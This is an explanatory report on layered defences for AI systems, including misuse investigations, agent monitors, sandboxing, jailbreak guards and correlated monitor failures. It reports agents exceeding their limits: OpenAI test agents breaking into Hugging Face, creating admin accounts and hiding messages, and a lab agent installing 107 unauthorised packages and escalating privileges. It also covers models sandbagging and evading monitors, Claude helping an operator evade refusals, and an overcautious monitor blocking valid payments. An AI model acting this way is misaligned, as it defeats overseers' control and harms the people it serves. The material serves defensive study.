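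Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, after the sustained activity set off an alarm. Over the next ten days it investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It used Claude extensively to analyse the data. By the time it published its account in November, it had improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and was prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

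Ten days is quick for an investigation into about 30 targets but slow compared with the attack. In one example, Claude needed two to six hours to log in to a database with stolen credentials, extract the contents and sort them by their value to a spy. A human operator spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results. Under the time rule, a response has to arrive within those hours to prevent that theft. Anthropic banned some accounts during the ten days, so it may have stopped some thefts, but the number isn't in its report.

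Bans also couldn't undo break-ins that had already succeeded. In the database example, Claude created a hidden user account that would let the attackers back in, and Anthropic found evidence that they had passed their access on to other teams. Only the victims could shut off that access, so telling them was as important as removing the attackers' access to Claude.

### An operator who came back

A case from May 2026 covers what happened after the attackers were banned. Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, to study how it could spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such work can help people design vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. Although the classifier had blocked every related exchange, Anthropic investigated because the applicants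 were civilian researchers who planned to do the work at a military institute.

The investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers covert access to American AI models. The researchers were in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve, so the platform sent their traffic through the United States and used a service with zero data retention to hide its content. By the end of May, Anthropic had banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and warned governments and other AI companies.

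The operator was back within days. Within weeks the platform's developers were working from ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the researchers could still reach Claude through partners that kept no data. The developers also changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' models, which refused less, and wrote a test that failed if such a question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers described it as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. Claude also helped edit the results of the chikungunya research, which the researchers now described in terms of what the virus had lost.

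Anthropic's classifier flagged the first request, and that one alarm led to the discovery of a whole network. The bans delayed the network by only a few days. The rerouting is harder to assess. It succeeded for Anthropic by keeping dangerous questions away from Claude, but if another model answered them, the overall risk may not have fallen. That possibility is the best argument for sharing findings between companies.

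Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant any harm. Its own investigators are the source for both this case and the espionage campaign, and the company says it publishes its most notable cases rather than typical ones. Its reports also can't include campaigns it never detected.

### Stopping an agent while it works

When an AI agent can do damage in minutes, a response that begins with an investigation will often be too late. OpenAI tightened its internal controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Whenever someone inside the company runs an Astra model with tools, a monitor now looks for signs that the model is acting against its instructions. If the monitor finds something serious, it pages staff who can stop the work. The company also paused internal projects that didn't yet meet its new rules.

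The monitor gives each problem a priority, and a problem with the highest priority triggers a page to the security team. Rating an attack too low can therefore be as bad as missing it. In one test, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, a secret sabotage task during ordinary coding work. Sol had some success in avoiding the highest priority. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a coding test on purpose and to hide this from the monitors. The first stage of the production monitor flagged only 2.1% of these cases. Because OpenAI told both models to misbehave, these results measure what the models can do, not how often they would do it without being told to.

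Customers get a version of the same system. It checks the agent's reasoning and actions for behaviour that the user didn't ask for, such as sending private data elsewhere or deleting files. Many prompt injections would show up as the same kind of behaviour. In a severe case the system can pause or end the conversation without waiting for a person. In some products the user can then read an explanation, look at what the agent did and decide whether to let it continue. Conversations held through OpenAI's programming interface can't resume once the monitor stops them. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their own security teams.

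In this catch-and-contain design, the monitor runs alongside the agent, and OpenAI concedes that harmful actions can happen before the monitor intervenes.

### Repairing the defence

Banning an account doesn't stop anyone else who knows the jailbreak from using it. To block the jailbreak itself, the developer has to change the model or its monitors. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works when the defender has seen only a few attacks. They took one example of each of several jailbreak strategies, had a language model write many variations, and trained an input classifier to block them. The classifier cut the success rate of jailbreaks similar to the examples by a factor of more than 240, and of less similar ones by a factor of more than 15.

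Rapid response depends on somebody noticing the first example of an attack, and investigations of misuse can provide such examples. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and summarised what each had done. It then updated Claude's classifiers to detect the most dangerous users and extended its probes to cover the warning signs it had found.

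Developers now also produce attacks themselves. OpenAI used an automated attacker called GPT-Red to generate jailbreaks and prompt injections for Astra's training. In a later test, Astra refused 97.3% of prompts in the high-risk biology category, compared with 5.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For cyberattack prompts, the rates were 91.5% and 59.0%. The comparison favours Astra because the prompts came from attacker programs that had practised beating earlier models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra's resistance extended beyond the attacks it was trained on.

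Astra's resistance to prompt injection improved too. On OpenAI's test of instructions planted in outside material, the failure rate per query fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

Training a model to refuse more attacks can also make it refuse more harmless questions. Astra's score for avoiding unnecessary refusals on harmless biology questions fell from 0.989 to 0.978. If the score is the share of questions the model didn't refuse, its refusal rate roughly doubled, from 1.1% to 2.2%.

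A fix can also stop working when the developer next changes the model. OpenAI therefore reruns old jailbreaks against new models, and it found no significant regressions in Astra. Its search for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added fixes and continues to test them against new variations. Four outside red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

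A repair reduces s in the repeated-attempts formula. A tenfold reduction cuts the success rate of the attacker with 100 accounts from 63% to 9.5%. A repair can also increase d, because an attacker who keeps using a known jailbreak is now likely to set off the alarm. But searching for weaknesses takes a lot of computing. One part of the automated testing used an estimated 200,000 hours of processor time just to run the model under attack. OpenAI still expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort.

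## How are agents that can act on their own protected?

An AI agent can do a lot of damage before anyone reads an alarm, even when nobody is attacking it. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an incident at a university lab, whose head forwarded an article about a programming tool to the lab's main agent. Six hours earlier, an oversight agent had told the main agent not to install that tool. When the head of the lab wrote "continué", meaning "keep talking", the main agent took this as approval and installed 107 unauthorised components. It also overwrote the register of its own skills and tried to run a command as administrator. When a step failed, it tried one that needed more privileges. This went on for 12 minutes and ended only because the head of the lab noticed and told it to stop.

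The oversight agent found one unauthorised package in its routine review about 18 hours later. The lab discovered the 107 components and the damaged register only in a fuller audit days afterwards. The earlier refusal had no effect because it was just a message that no software enforced. An ordinary permission setting did block the administrator command.

### Checks before an action and reviews afterwards

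Whether to check an action in advance, as runtime filtering does, or review it afterwards depends mainly on whether anyone can undo it.

Actions that can't be undone have to be checked before an agent takes them. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent decides to delete a customer database that has no backup. A review the next morning could only establish what the company had lost. Checking every email draft in advance would waste time, because the user can correct or discard a draft. But sending an email can't be reversed, so the check belongs between drafting and sending.

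A developer can sometimes make a dangerous action reversible. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a system that copies a file before an agent overwrites or deletes it. By default, it keeps up to 100 copies for no more than 30 days. Restoring a recent copy limits the harm from a wrong deletion. But a copy can't undo a sent email or a data leak, so Fokou recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect the outside world.

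OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra to follow a confirmation policy, which requires the model to ask the user before making purchases or sending certain messages. In OpenAI's tests, which used simulated workplaces designed to invite mistakes, the policy reduced the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. It did not reduce Astra's rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. The policy also relies on the model recognising when to ask, and a model deceived by a prompt injection may fail to do so.

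Software can impose the check instead. In OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, a second model reviews certain commands that would run outside the sandbox and blocks any that look unsafe. A blocked agent may look for another route, as the lab's agent did. In a test that started just after a refusal, Sol tried to get round it in 5% of runs, usually by retrying a similar command, while Astra never tried.

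Asking a person to approve every action would bring back the problem of tired reviewers. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends asking users to confirm high-stakes or irreversible actions. It warns that these prompts may create only an illusion of oversight if users click through them.

### Why resisting 99.79% of attacks may not be enough

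The earlier failure rates from OpenAI's prompt-injection test mean that Sol resisted 96.23% of attacks and Astra 99.79%. Astra fails about once in 476 attacks, compared with once in 27 for Sol. If each attack has the same independent chance of success, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.9979ⁿ

where n is the number of attacks the agent reads. The chance is 2% for 10 attacks, 19% for 100 and 88% for 1,000.

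Most web pages and emails contain no attack. If one page in a thousand contains one, an agent that reads 10,000 pages meets about ten attacks and has a 2% chance of obeying at least one. One user might accept that risk, but a company running a thousand such agents should expect about 21 successful attacks, and one may be enough to leak its customer records.

The real rate also depends on who writes the attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, tried 1,810 selected attacks on the same models. An attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. At OpenAI's rate of 0.21% per attack, 15 independent attempts would succeed only about 3% of the time. The two tests used different attacks and settings, so neither figure predicts how often attacks on a particular agent will succeed. In both tests, enough attacks succeeded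 that a developer has to limit what an agent can do after it has been fooled.

### Limits enforced by ordinary code

The simplest limit is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. For example, an agent that summarises sales figures needs permission to read one database table, but not to delete it.

The Frontier Model Forum also recommends considering an agent's kinds of access in combination. An agent is especially exposed to data theft if it can read private data, read text from strangers and send information out. Practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of these abilities blocks the theft. For example, an email agent could read messages only from trusted senders, see only part of the inbox, or write only to approved addresses. Each restriction makes the agent less useful. Some developers offer a "logged out" mode,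 in which a browsing agent works without the user's credentials and so has less private data to leak.

Privileges can also change with what the agent is reading. The NCSC's David C would give a model reading a stranger's email only the privileges the stranger would get. Suppose an agent normally has access to its user's inbox, calendar and bank account. When it opens the stranger's email, software outside the model withdraws all three. The agent can still summarise the email, because the stranger could already send the user text. If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox, the model may try to obey, but the software blocks the attempt.

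This rule also blocks some honest requests. If the stranger asks for a meeting on Tuesday, the agent can't check the calendar without the user's approval. The agent's privileges have to stay low while the stranger's words remain in the model's context or memory. The Forum warns that malicious text stored in an agent's memory can reappear in later decisions, so restoring full access when the agent closes the email could only delay the attack.

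Granting permissions for a single step and then revoking them is still an open research problem, according to the Forum. One difficulty is that people want agents for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day, which need the same access each time.

### Making the plan before reading the data

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) fixes an agent's plan before any untrusted text arrives. One language model reads the user's request and writes the plan as a short program, without ever seeing the untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program.

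Suppose a user asks the agent to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a named colleague. The planning model writes three steps: fetch the notes, have the quarantined model summarise them, and send the summary to the colleague. If the notes contain a hidden instruction to email a stranger, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only write a bad summary. Untrusted text may affect which of the planned branches the program takes, but it can't add a step. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this guarantee control-flow integrity.

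*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection can still alter a value the program uses. If the program takes the recipient's address from the notes, whoever wrote the notes can substitute their own address. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its origin and permitted uses, and checks these labels against security policies before every tool call. One policy might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't authorised to read it. Someone has to write these policies, and the policies don't ensure that a summary is true. A planted sentence could still lead the agent to report that the meeting approved a payment when it didn't.

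CaMeL makes agents less useful because the planning model has to plan before seeing any tool output. It needs the format of that output in advance, and it can't plan for a request such as "do whatever is on this list". Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks that a coordinating agent shared among four specialists. It reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters, according to tests in *ToolFence* (2026).

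The guarantee doesn't carry over from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. They had planted a line in the applicant database with an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents kept to their plans. But the coordinating agent pasted the summary, including the planted line, into its request to the third agent. The third agent's planning model treated the line as part of its user's request and added a step that emailed the data to the outside address.

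Their protocol resembles the parameterised queries used to prevent SQL injection. The coordinating agent sends its instruction and the data separately, and the interpreter prevents the agent from mixing them. On a benchmark of planted instructions, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the new protocol. On the professional tasks, the protocol lowered the average success rate by another 3.2 points. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark even without CaMeL, so the attacks may not have been very strong. The protocol's design, which keeps untrusted text away from the planning models, is a better reason to trust it than the benchmark results.

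### Parallax

CaMeL suits tasks that an agent can plan in advance. Parallax, which Fokou published in April 2026, checks each action as the agent proposes it, so the agent can decide what to do as it goes. Fokou assumes an attacker has already taken over the model. The model therefore runs in a closed process with no access to files and no tools of its own. It sends proposed actions to a separate program, which checks them and carries out those that pass.

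The checks form a cascade of four tiers. Fixed rules settle the clear cases, for example by forbidding any access to the folder that holds login keys. The second tier uses 37 patterns typical of attacks and a small trained classifier, either of which can block an action. A language model then judges some of the less certain cases. It sees only the proposed action, not the conversation, so an attacker has less room to influence it. The last tier is the user. Parallax blocks the action if nobody answers within five minutes or if any of the checks breaks down.

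Fokou tested Parallax by feeding it 280 harmful actions directly, as if from a hijacked model:

| Tier | Attacks stopped | Typical time per check |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 43 | under 1 millisecond |
| Patterns and classifier | 163 | 1.9 seconds |
| Language model | 73 | 2.1 seconds |
| Human | 1 | up to 5 minutes allowed |

These counts add up to 280, but in its default setting Parallax stopped 277 attacks, or 98.9%. The language model wrongly approved the other three. One was a command that lists a computer's environment variables, which can include passwords. The model classified it as harmless because the command only reads data.

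The default setting blocked none of 50 legitimate actions. With so few cases, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 6%, which would constantly irritate anyone whose agent takes hundreds of actions a day. The strictest setting stopped all 280 attacks but also blocked 18 of the 50 legitimate actions, 14 of them because of the classifier. Fokou had trained the classifier to recognise prompt injections in text, and it was poor at judging actions such as writing a file. In the default setting, seven kinds of action skip the classifier and go to the language model.

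Fokou wrote both the defence and the attacks, and added rules and 17 attack patterns after early tests exposed gaps. The 98.9% therefore measures how well Parallax handles attacks its designer had thought of. An adaptive attacker would look for others. For example, Parallax checks the command that runs a script but doesn't read the script itself, which a hijacked agent could have written.

The human tier has hardly been tested. Fokou wrote 12 cases that were meant to reach it, including database migrations and sensitive messages, but only four did, and the test software supplied the human's answers. Software in the earlier tiers decided the other eight, which Fokou considers correct because the human is a last resort. But seven of the 12 actions were legitimate, so the software must have decided at least three legitimate cases meant for a person.

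### Detection and response at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested detection and response at two companies. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability, and some of the agents went outside the test to look for answers. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. They first ran their own commands on one of its servers on Saturday, July 11, and gained administrator-level access to several groups of machines less than 13 hours later.

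Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. Its monitoring software uses language models to sort security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the break-in. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026), the company closed the flaws, revoked the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. It did not yet know whose agents were responsible.

Investigators then had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. They first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. This false positive hindered the victims' investigation of the attack. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

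OpenAI missed earlier chances to intervene. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it didn't know about the messages or understand their significance. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed the tests.

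On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's security software raised an alarm on July 19 over unusual use of internal credentials. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21. The alarm came eight days after the agents first ran commands at Hugging Face, and more than seven weeks after the first warning signs.

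Once OpenAI understood the problem, it acted within hours. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how staff removed 22 administrator accounts created by the agents and disabled 311 file stores the agents had used for messages. OpenAI stopped the hacking test and then blocked anyone from running it again. By July 23 it believed it had shut down all work using the family of models mainly responsible, but on July 29 it found another version still running.

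The agents could also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An attacker with such credentials might be able to interfere with the monitoring, which is a good reason to deny agents access to the systems that monitor them.

OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company used the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour.

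Besides monitoring Astra, OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. If the staff who answer a page can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they should now pause the work instead of letting the agents continue. Hugging Face also changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

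OpenAI aims to page staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity. With another 30 minutes to investigate, the response could take an hour, which is short compared with the 13 hours the agents needed at Hugging Face. An hour would still be far too slow for an agent like the one at the university lab, which did its damage in 12 minutes. OpenAI is working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the page, and eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

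## How much protection does each extra layer add?

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks, and any one of them can stop an attack by itself. Their miss rates can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently, meaning that an attack that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. In that case, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

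False positives add up when any layer can block a request. Three layers that each flag 1% of harmless requests would together block about 3% of them. If at least two of the three had to agree to block a request, false positives would fall to about 0.03%, but 2.8% of attacks would get through.

### Common-cause failure

Two backup pumps in the same basement are little better than one if the basement floods. Engineers call this a common-cause failure: several layers fail at once for the same reason. The beta-factor model from reliability engineering is a simple way to include it in the calculation. A fraction β of each layer's failures comes from causes that defeat every layer, and the rest are independent. For n layers that each miss a share q of attacks,

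joint miss rate = β × q + ((1 − β) × q)ⁿ

If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, and a tenth of each layer's misses are common to all three, the joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09³, or about 1.1%. That is about eleven times the 0.1% rate they would have if their misses were independent.

| Share of misses in common (β) | 2 layers | 3 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 0.10% | 0.001% |
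| 1% | 1.08% | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 1.81% | 1.07% | 1.00% |
| 50% | 5.25% | 5.01% | 5.00% |

Adding layers can't reduce the joint miss rate below β × q. With β at 10%, going from three layers to five reduces the rate only from 1.07% to 1.00%. Keeping three layers and halving β would reduce it to 0.59%.

The model is crude because real layers may share some failures in pairs and others in larger groups. It also assumes a fixed mix of attacks, but an attacker who keeps trying will eventually find an attack that all the layers miss and can then reuse it. The 1.1% therefore can't be used to estimate how often a determined attacker would succeed.

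### Why AI layers share failures

Language models learn from much the same internet text and have similar designs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs. A developer who buys the best monitor from each of three companies may therefore get monitors that miss many of the same attacks.

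That figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often they fail together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. On 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. The paper suggests overlapping training data as one cause. But some of this correlation would appear between any sensible forecasters, because an unlikely event makes them all wrong at once.

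Layers may also fail together because they read the same text. If a prompt filter, the model and an answer filter all read the same disguised request, one good disguise may fool all three. In an experiment on payments that separated the two causes, what the monitors read mattered far more than whether they shared a model.

### Twelve monitors and three documents

*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested monitors for an agent that pays invoices. The agent proposes a payment and attaches a note justifying it, and twelve monitors each vote to approve or block the payment. The monitors are three copies each of four small language models. One copy of each model reads the emailed invoice, another reads the company's own record of the vendor, and the third reads the vendor's web portal. All twelve also read the agent's note. The monitors failed in three ways.

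The first was fraud, where an attacker had to corrupt one of the three sources to get a payment approved, and this fooled only the monitors reading that source. This pattern held in 99.9% of 3,120 attempts. Text in the agent's note hardly ever persuaded a monitor to approve a fraud. Stronger models didn't help against forged documents. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra gave a wrong verdict exactly when the attacker had forged the source they were reading, so three of the best models reading the same forged invoice in effect give no more protection than one.

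Zanolini calls the second failure obedience. An attacker can try to block a correct payment by planting an instruction, such as a fake security notice, in the agent's note. This may work on monitors regardless of which source they read. Zanolini tried 38 such notes, each aimed at one or two of the four models. All 38 led the Ministral monitors to block at least half of the correct payments, but none had that effect on the Gemma monitors as a group. Size did not protect monitors, since the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 blocked 45% of the correct payments that such notes targeted. Opus and Astra followed none of the planted instructions, and Gemini 4 Argon followed one.

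The third, caution, was discovered by accident. A model that was supposed to write an attack refused, and its refusal ended up in the invoice email as the planted text. The refusal contained no instruction, but Opus treated it as a sign of tampering. In a follow-up test, Opus blocked 30% of correct payments whose invoices contained such a line, while Astra, Argon and DeepSeek blocked none. A careful accountant might also have stopped those payments, but an attacker can exploit that caution to delay a company's payments.

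Across pairs of the twelve small monitors, reading the same source predicted failing together under attack (rank correlation 0.698). Neither running the same model (0.010) nor making the same mistakes in the absence of an attack (−0.113) did. The last result is a problem for anyone who plans to check independence on ordinary traffic, because two monitors can look independent there and still fail together under attack.

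### Counting sources instead of votes

Requiring all twelve monitors to approve a payment is the rule from the opening calculation, in which any layer can stop an attack. In Zanolini's tests, this rule approved no frauds but blocked 99% of correct payments, including those under attack. A simple majority rule blocked 57% of correct payments, and the best rule based on counting or weighting votes blocked 7.4%. A rule that approved a payment when the approving monitors had read at least two different sources blocked 0.9%. It let through 0.1% of frauds, the same rate as the best voting rule.

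One attack defeated this arrangement with a single planted note, which led ten of the twelve monitors to block correct payments. The other two, which both read the invoice, still approved them. A forged invoice could produce the same votes on a fraudulent payment, so any rule based on these votes must either approve the fraudulent payment or block the correct ones. Zanolini had predicted that no attack would do this, and reports the failure as a negative result.

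Adding a thirteenth monitor, a rule engine, solved the problem for every attack in the study. A rule engine is ordinary software that compares the payment's details with the vendor record and can't be persuaded by a note. When its approval was included, the approving monitors had again read two sources. A rule engine can still be fooled by a forged record, and it can't detect a duplicate payment that matches every record.

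Zanolini advises giving monitors independent sources, choosing models that resist planted instructions, hiding the agent's note from the monitors, and including a rule engine. Two sources that draw on the same upstream data count as one, and an attacker who corrupts two independent sources still succeeds.

The numbers come from one invented payment task and fairly weak attackers. Counting sources works better than counting votes only when an attacker can talk some of the monitors into blocking. With Opus and Astra as the monitors, several voting rules did equally well. Zanolini also concedes that three rule engines could do the whole job without AI if all three sources were structured records.

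### Stacking guards on a chatbot

A chatbot's monitors can usually check only the conversation, not a vendor record. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tests combinations of 15 defences across three stages. Input guards block suspicious prompts, input modification adds protective text to the prompt, and output guards check the answer along with the prompt. The main results cover two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, against five jailbreaks chosen from a set of 19.

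Their results let us check the multiplication directly. The table covers three output guards on Vicuna against two of the jailbreaks, DSN and ReNeLLM. DSN adds text that discourages refusals. ReNeLLM uses a language model to reword the request and nest it inside another task. Each figure is a jailbreak's success rate with the guards in place divided by its success rate without them.

| Output guard | DSN | ReNeLLM |
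|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.1% | 26.8% |
| WildGuard | 10.5% | 22.2% |
| GuardReasoner | 11.8% | 22.6% |
| All three, if independent | 0.12% | 1.3% |
| All three, measured | 4.6% | 1.7% |

Against DSN, each of the three guards missed a little over 10% of attacks, close to the rate in the opening example. Together they missed 4.6%, which is 37 times the rate expected if their misses were independent. In the beta-factor model, this means about 40% of each guard's misses were common to all three. Against ReNeLLM, the same guards' combined miss rate was close to the rate expected under independence, so β depends on the attack as well as on the layers.

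DSN leaves the request in plain words, so the guards may have classified some of the same requests as harmless. Luo and Han acknowledge that current policies may allow some requests in their test set, so some shared misses may not have been mistakes. The comparison is also rough because each attack round includes five tries for DSN and 20 for ReNeLLM.

Combining stages helped more than adding guards within one stage. A pair of input guards cut attack success by an average of 82.3%, a pair of output guards cut it by 83.7%, and all four together cut it by 94.6%. Adding a third output guard to the output pair increased the reduction only to 86.7%, and adding a fourth increased it to 87.6%.

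Theben​efit of combining guards depended on the attack, a difference that averages hide. On Vicuna, the input guards let through 48% of ReNeLLM attacks, the output guards 11%, and the two pairs together 4%. The output guards added no protection against SeqBreak, which disguises a request as part of something like a question bank or a game. The input guards let through 19% of those attacks, the output guards 56%, and the two pairs together 20%.

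A "self-reminder", a piece of text that tells the model to behave responsibly, helped when added to one set of guards but not another. Added to the two output guards, it left the average cut in jailbreak success at 83.7% and made ordinary answers worse. On Vicuna, it even raised the success rate of one jailbreak from 4% to 10%. Added to the four input and output guards, it raised the cut from 94.6% to 96.7%, removing almost two fifths of the successes that remained.

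For security, Luo and Han recommend combining two input guards, the self-reminder, and three output guards. This combination cut attack success by 97.4% and added about two seconds to each answer. On two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it cut attack success by 100% and 96.3%, but rejected about 8% of harmless prompts chosen to look risky. A lighter pair of input guards rejected 1.2% of those prompts and cut attack success by 90.4% and 84.8%.

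Luo and Han chose jailbreaks that worked well on unprotected models, so an attacker who studies the layers could do much better. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) tested a layered defence that had cut the success rate of ordinary attacks to 0% on one test set. It let through 71% of attacks from an attacker who adapted to its layers.

### The price of demanding agreement

Requiring checks to agree can make a decision much harder to fake, but genuine cases may be unable to meet the requirement. Fujiyama and Shamim (2026), in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, studied a tool that looks for weaknesses in web services and labels some findings as confirmed. An attacker who controls what the service sends back can forge the evidence for that label. In one test, adding the sentence "no password is returned to the client" to a response made two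 word-matching rules give the wrong result in 88% of cases.

Nine of the tool's 15 checks could be forged, and all nine relied on material the attacker could write. The other six relied on something out of the attacker's reach, such as a secret the tester had generated for that run. Whether a check used software or AI mattered much less, and a simple rule was easier to fool than a panel of AI judges. Forged evidence fooled the rule 97% of the time and the panel 6% of the time. A system that accepted confirmation from either one did worst and was fooled 99% of the time, because the attacker only had to fool the weaker one.

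Fujiyama and Shamim then required one unforgeable check or two forgeable ones. Attack success fell from 97% to 0%, but sensitivity (recall) on 39 findings from earlier scans fell from 100% to 18%. Each finding had triggered only one check, so there was nothing to corroborate it. The original 100% was guaranteed, because a finding counted as genuine if the original checks had confirmed it. Most of the evidence also came from a single application, and Shamim works for the company that makes the tool. The drop in sensitivity will differ elsewhere, but it will be large wherever genuine cases leave only one trace.

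A third verdict, "escalate", sends uncorroborated findings to a person, so the system doesn't have to risk accepting a forgery or discarding a genuine finding. With this verdict, the system missed no genuine findings and confirmed no forged ones in the test. Fujiyama and Shamim's claim that escalations occur only under attack is true of their harmless cases, but a person would also have to check the 82% of genuine findings that lacked corroboration. The system also escalated 97% of the forged evidence, so an attacker could send forgeries to exhaust the reviewers.

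Requiring two monitors to agree before a chatbot blocks a request weakens security, because an attack that only one of them detects gets through. A reasonable compromise is to escalate a request to human reviewers when one monitor flags it and block it when both do, if the reviewers have time for the extra cases.

### Choosing layers that fail differently

Zanolini's results suggest choosing layers first by what they use as input, then by who made them. A chatbot's developer has several kinds of evidence: the prompt, the answer, the model's activations, the account's history and sometimes the user's verified identity. A clever prompt can't change the last two. Anthropic's probe uses activations while its classifier uses text, which may be why the two agreed less than a pair of classifiers did.

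Restricting what a layer reads can protect it from some attacks but leave it open to others. McKenzie and colleagues kept the user's request away from their output classifier, so that a jailbreak that got past the input classifier wouldn't also reach the output classifier directly. But some of the attacks that beat Anthropic's first classifiers exploited this kind of separation. A developer who can afford two monitors might have one read only the answer and the other read the whole exchange.

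At least one layer should not depend on judging the attacker's text. Examples include Zanolini's rule engine and limits that ordinary code places on an agent's access.

The best way to evaluate a candidate layer is to run it on attacks that beat the existing layers and count how many it catches. Its overall recall can be misleading, because a monitor that catches 95% of attacks adds nothing if the existing layers already catch the same 95%. A monitor with a recall of 30% could add more protection if it catches attacks that the existing layers miss. The test attacks should include some from people who know what the existing layers are.

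### When another layer is not worth its cost

Suppose a chatbot handles a million exchanges a day, of which 100 are attacks. Each layer misses 10% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless exchanges, and β is 10%. With two layers, about 1.81 attacks a day get through. A third layer reduces this to about 1.07 but wrongly blocks up to 500 more exchanges a day, or up to roughly 700 for each extra attack stopped.

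A fourth layer of the same kind would stop 0.07 more attacks a day, or one every two weeks, and wrongly block up to 500 more exchanges a day, or about 7,500 for each attack stopped. It would also add computing and delay. A developer might accept that to prevent help with a biological weapon, but probably not to prevent an offensive poem. Redesigning the three existing layers so that they had half as many misses in common would stop about 0.5 more attacks a day, seven times as many as the fourth layer, and would not necessarily block more exchanges wrongly.

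## How is a defence specified when some attacks will succeed?

"The system cannot be jailbroken" is a poor requirement. Nobody knows how to build a useful chatbot that meets it, and testers could never confirm that one did, because the next attack might work even after a thousand have failed. A single successful attack also violates the requirement, whether it gets the model to repeat a textbook or to explain, step by step, how to grow a pathogen.

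The TL-15 rating for burglary safes avoids this problem by specifying the attackers, their tools, the damage that counts and the time the door must hold. A specification for an AI system can do the same, but it also needs to set maximum times for detection and response and state how much risk the developer accepts. If it doesn't state the accepted risk, people will disagree after the first successful attack about whether the defence has failed.

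### A sample specification

Suppose a company offers a chatbot with dangerous biological knowledge. Its specification might look like this, with figures chosen only for illustration:

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Up to three people with university training in biology, $20,000 and six months. They can buy accounts and use any published jailbreak. |
| Harm | The attackers get detailed, correct answers to at least ten of 20 test questions, which cover the steps from obtaining a dangerous pathogen to spreading it. |
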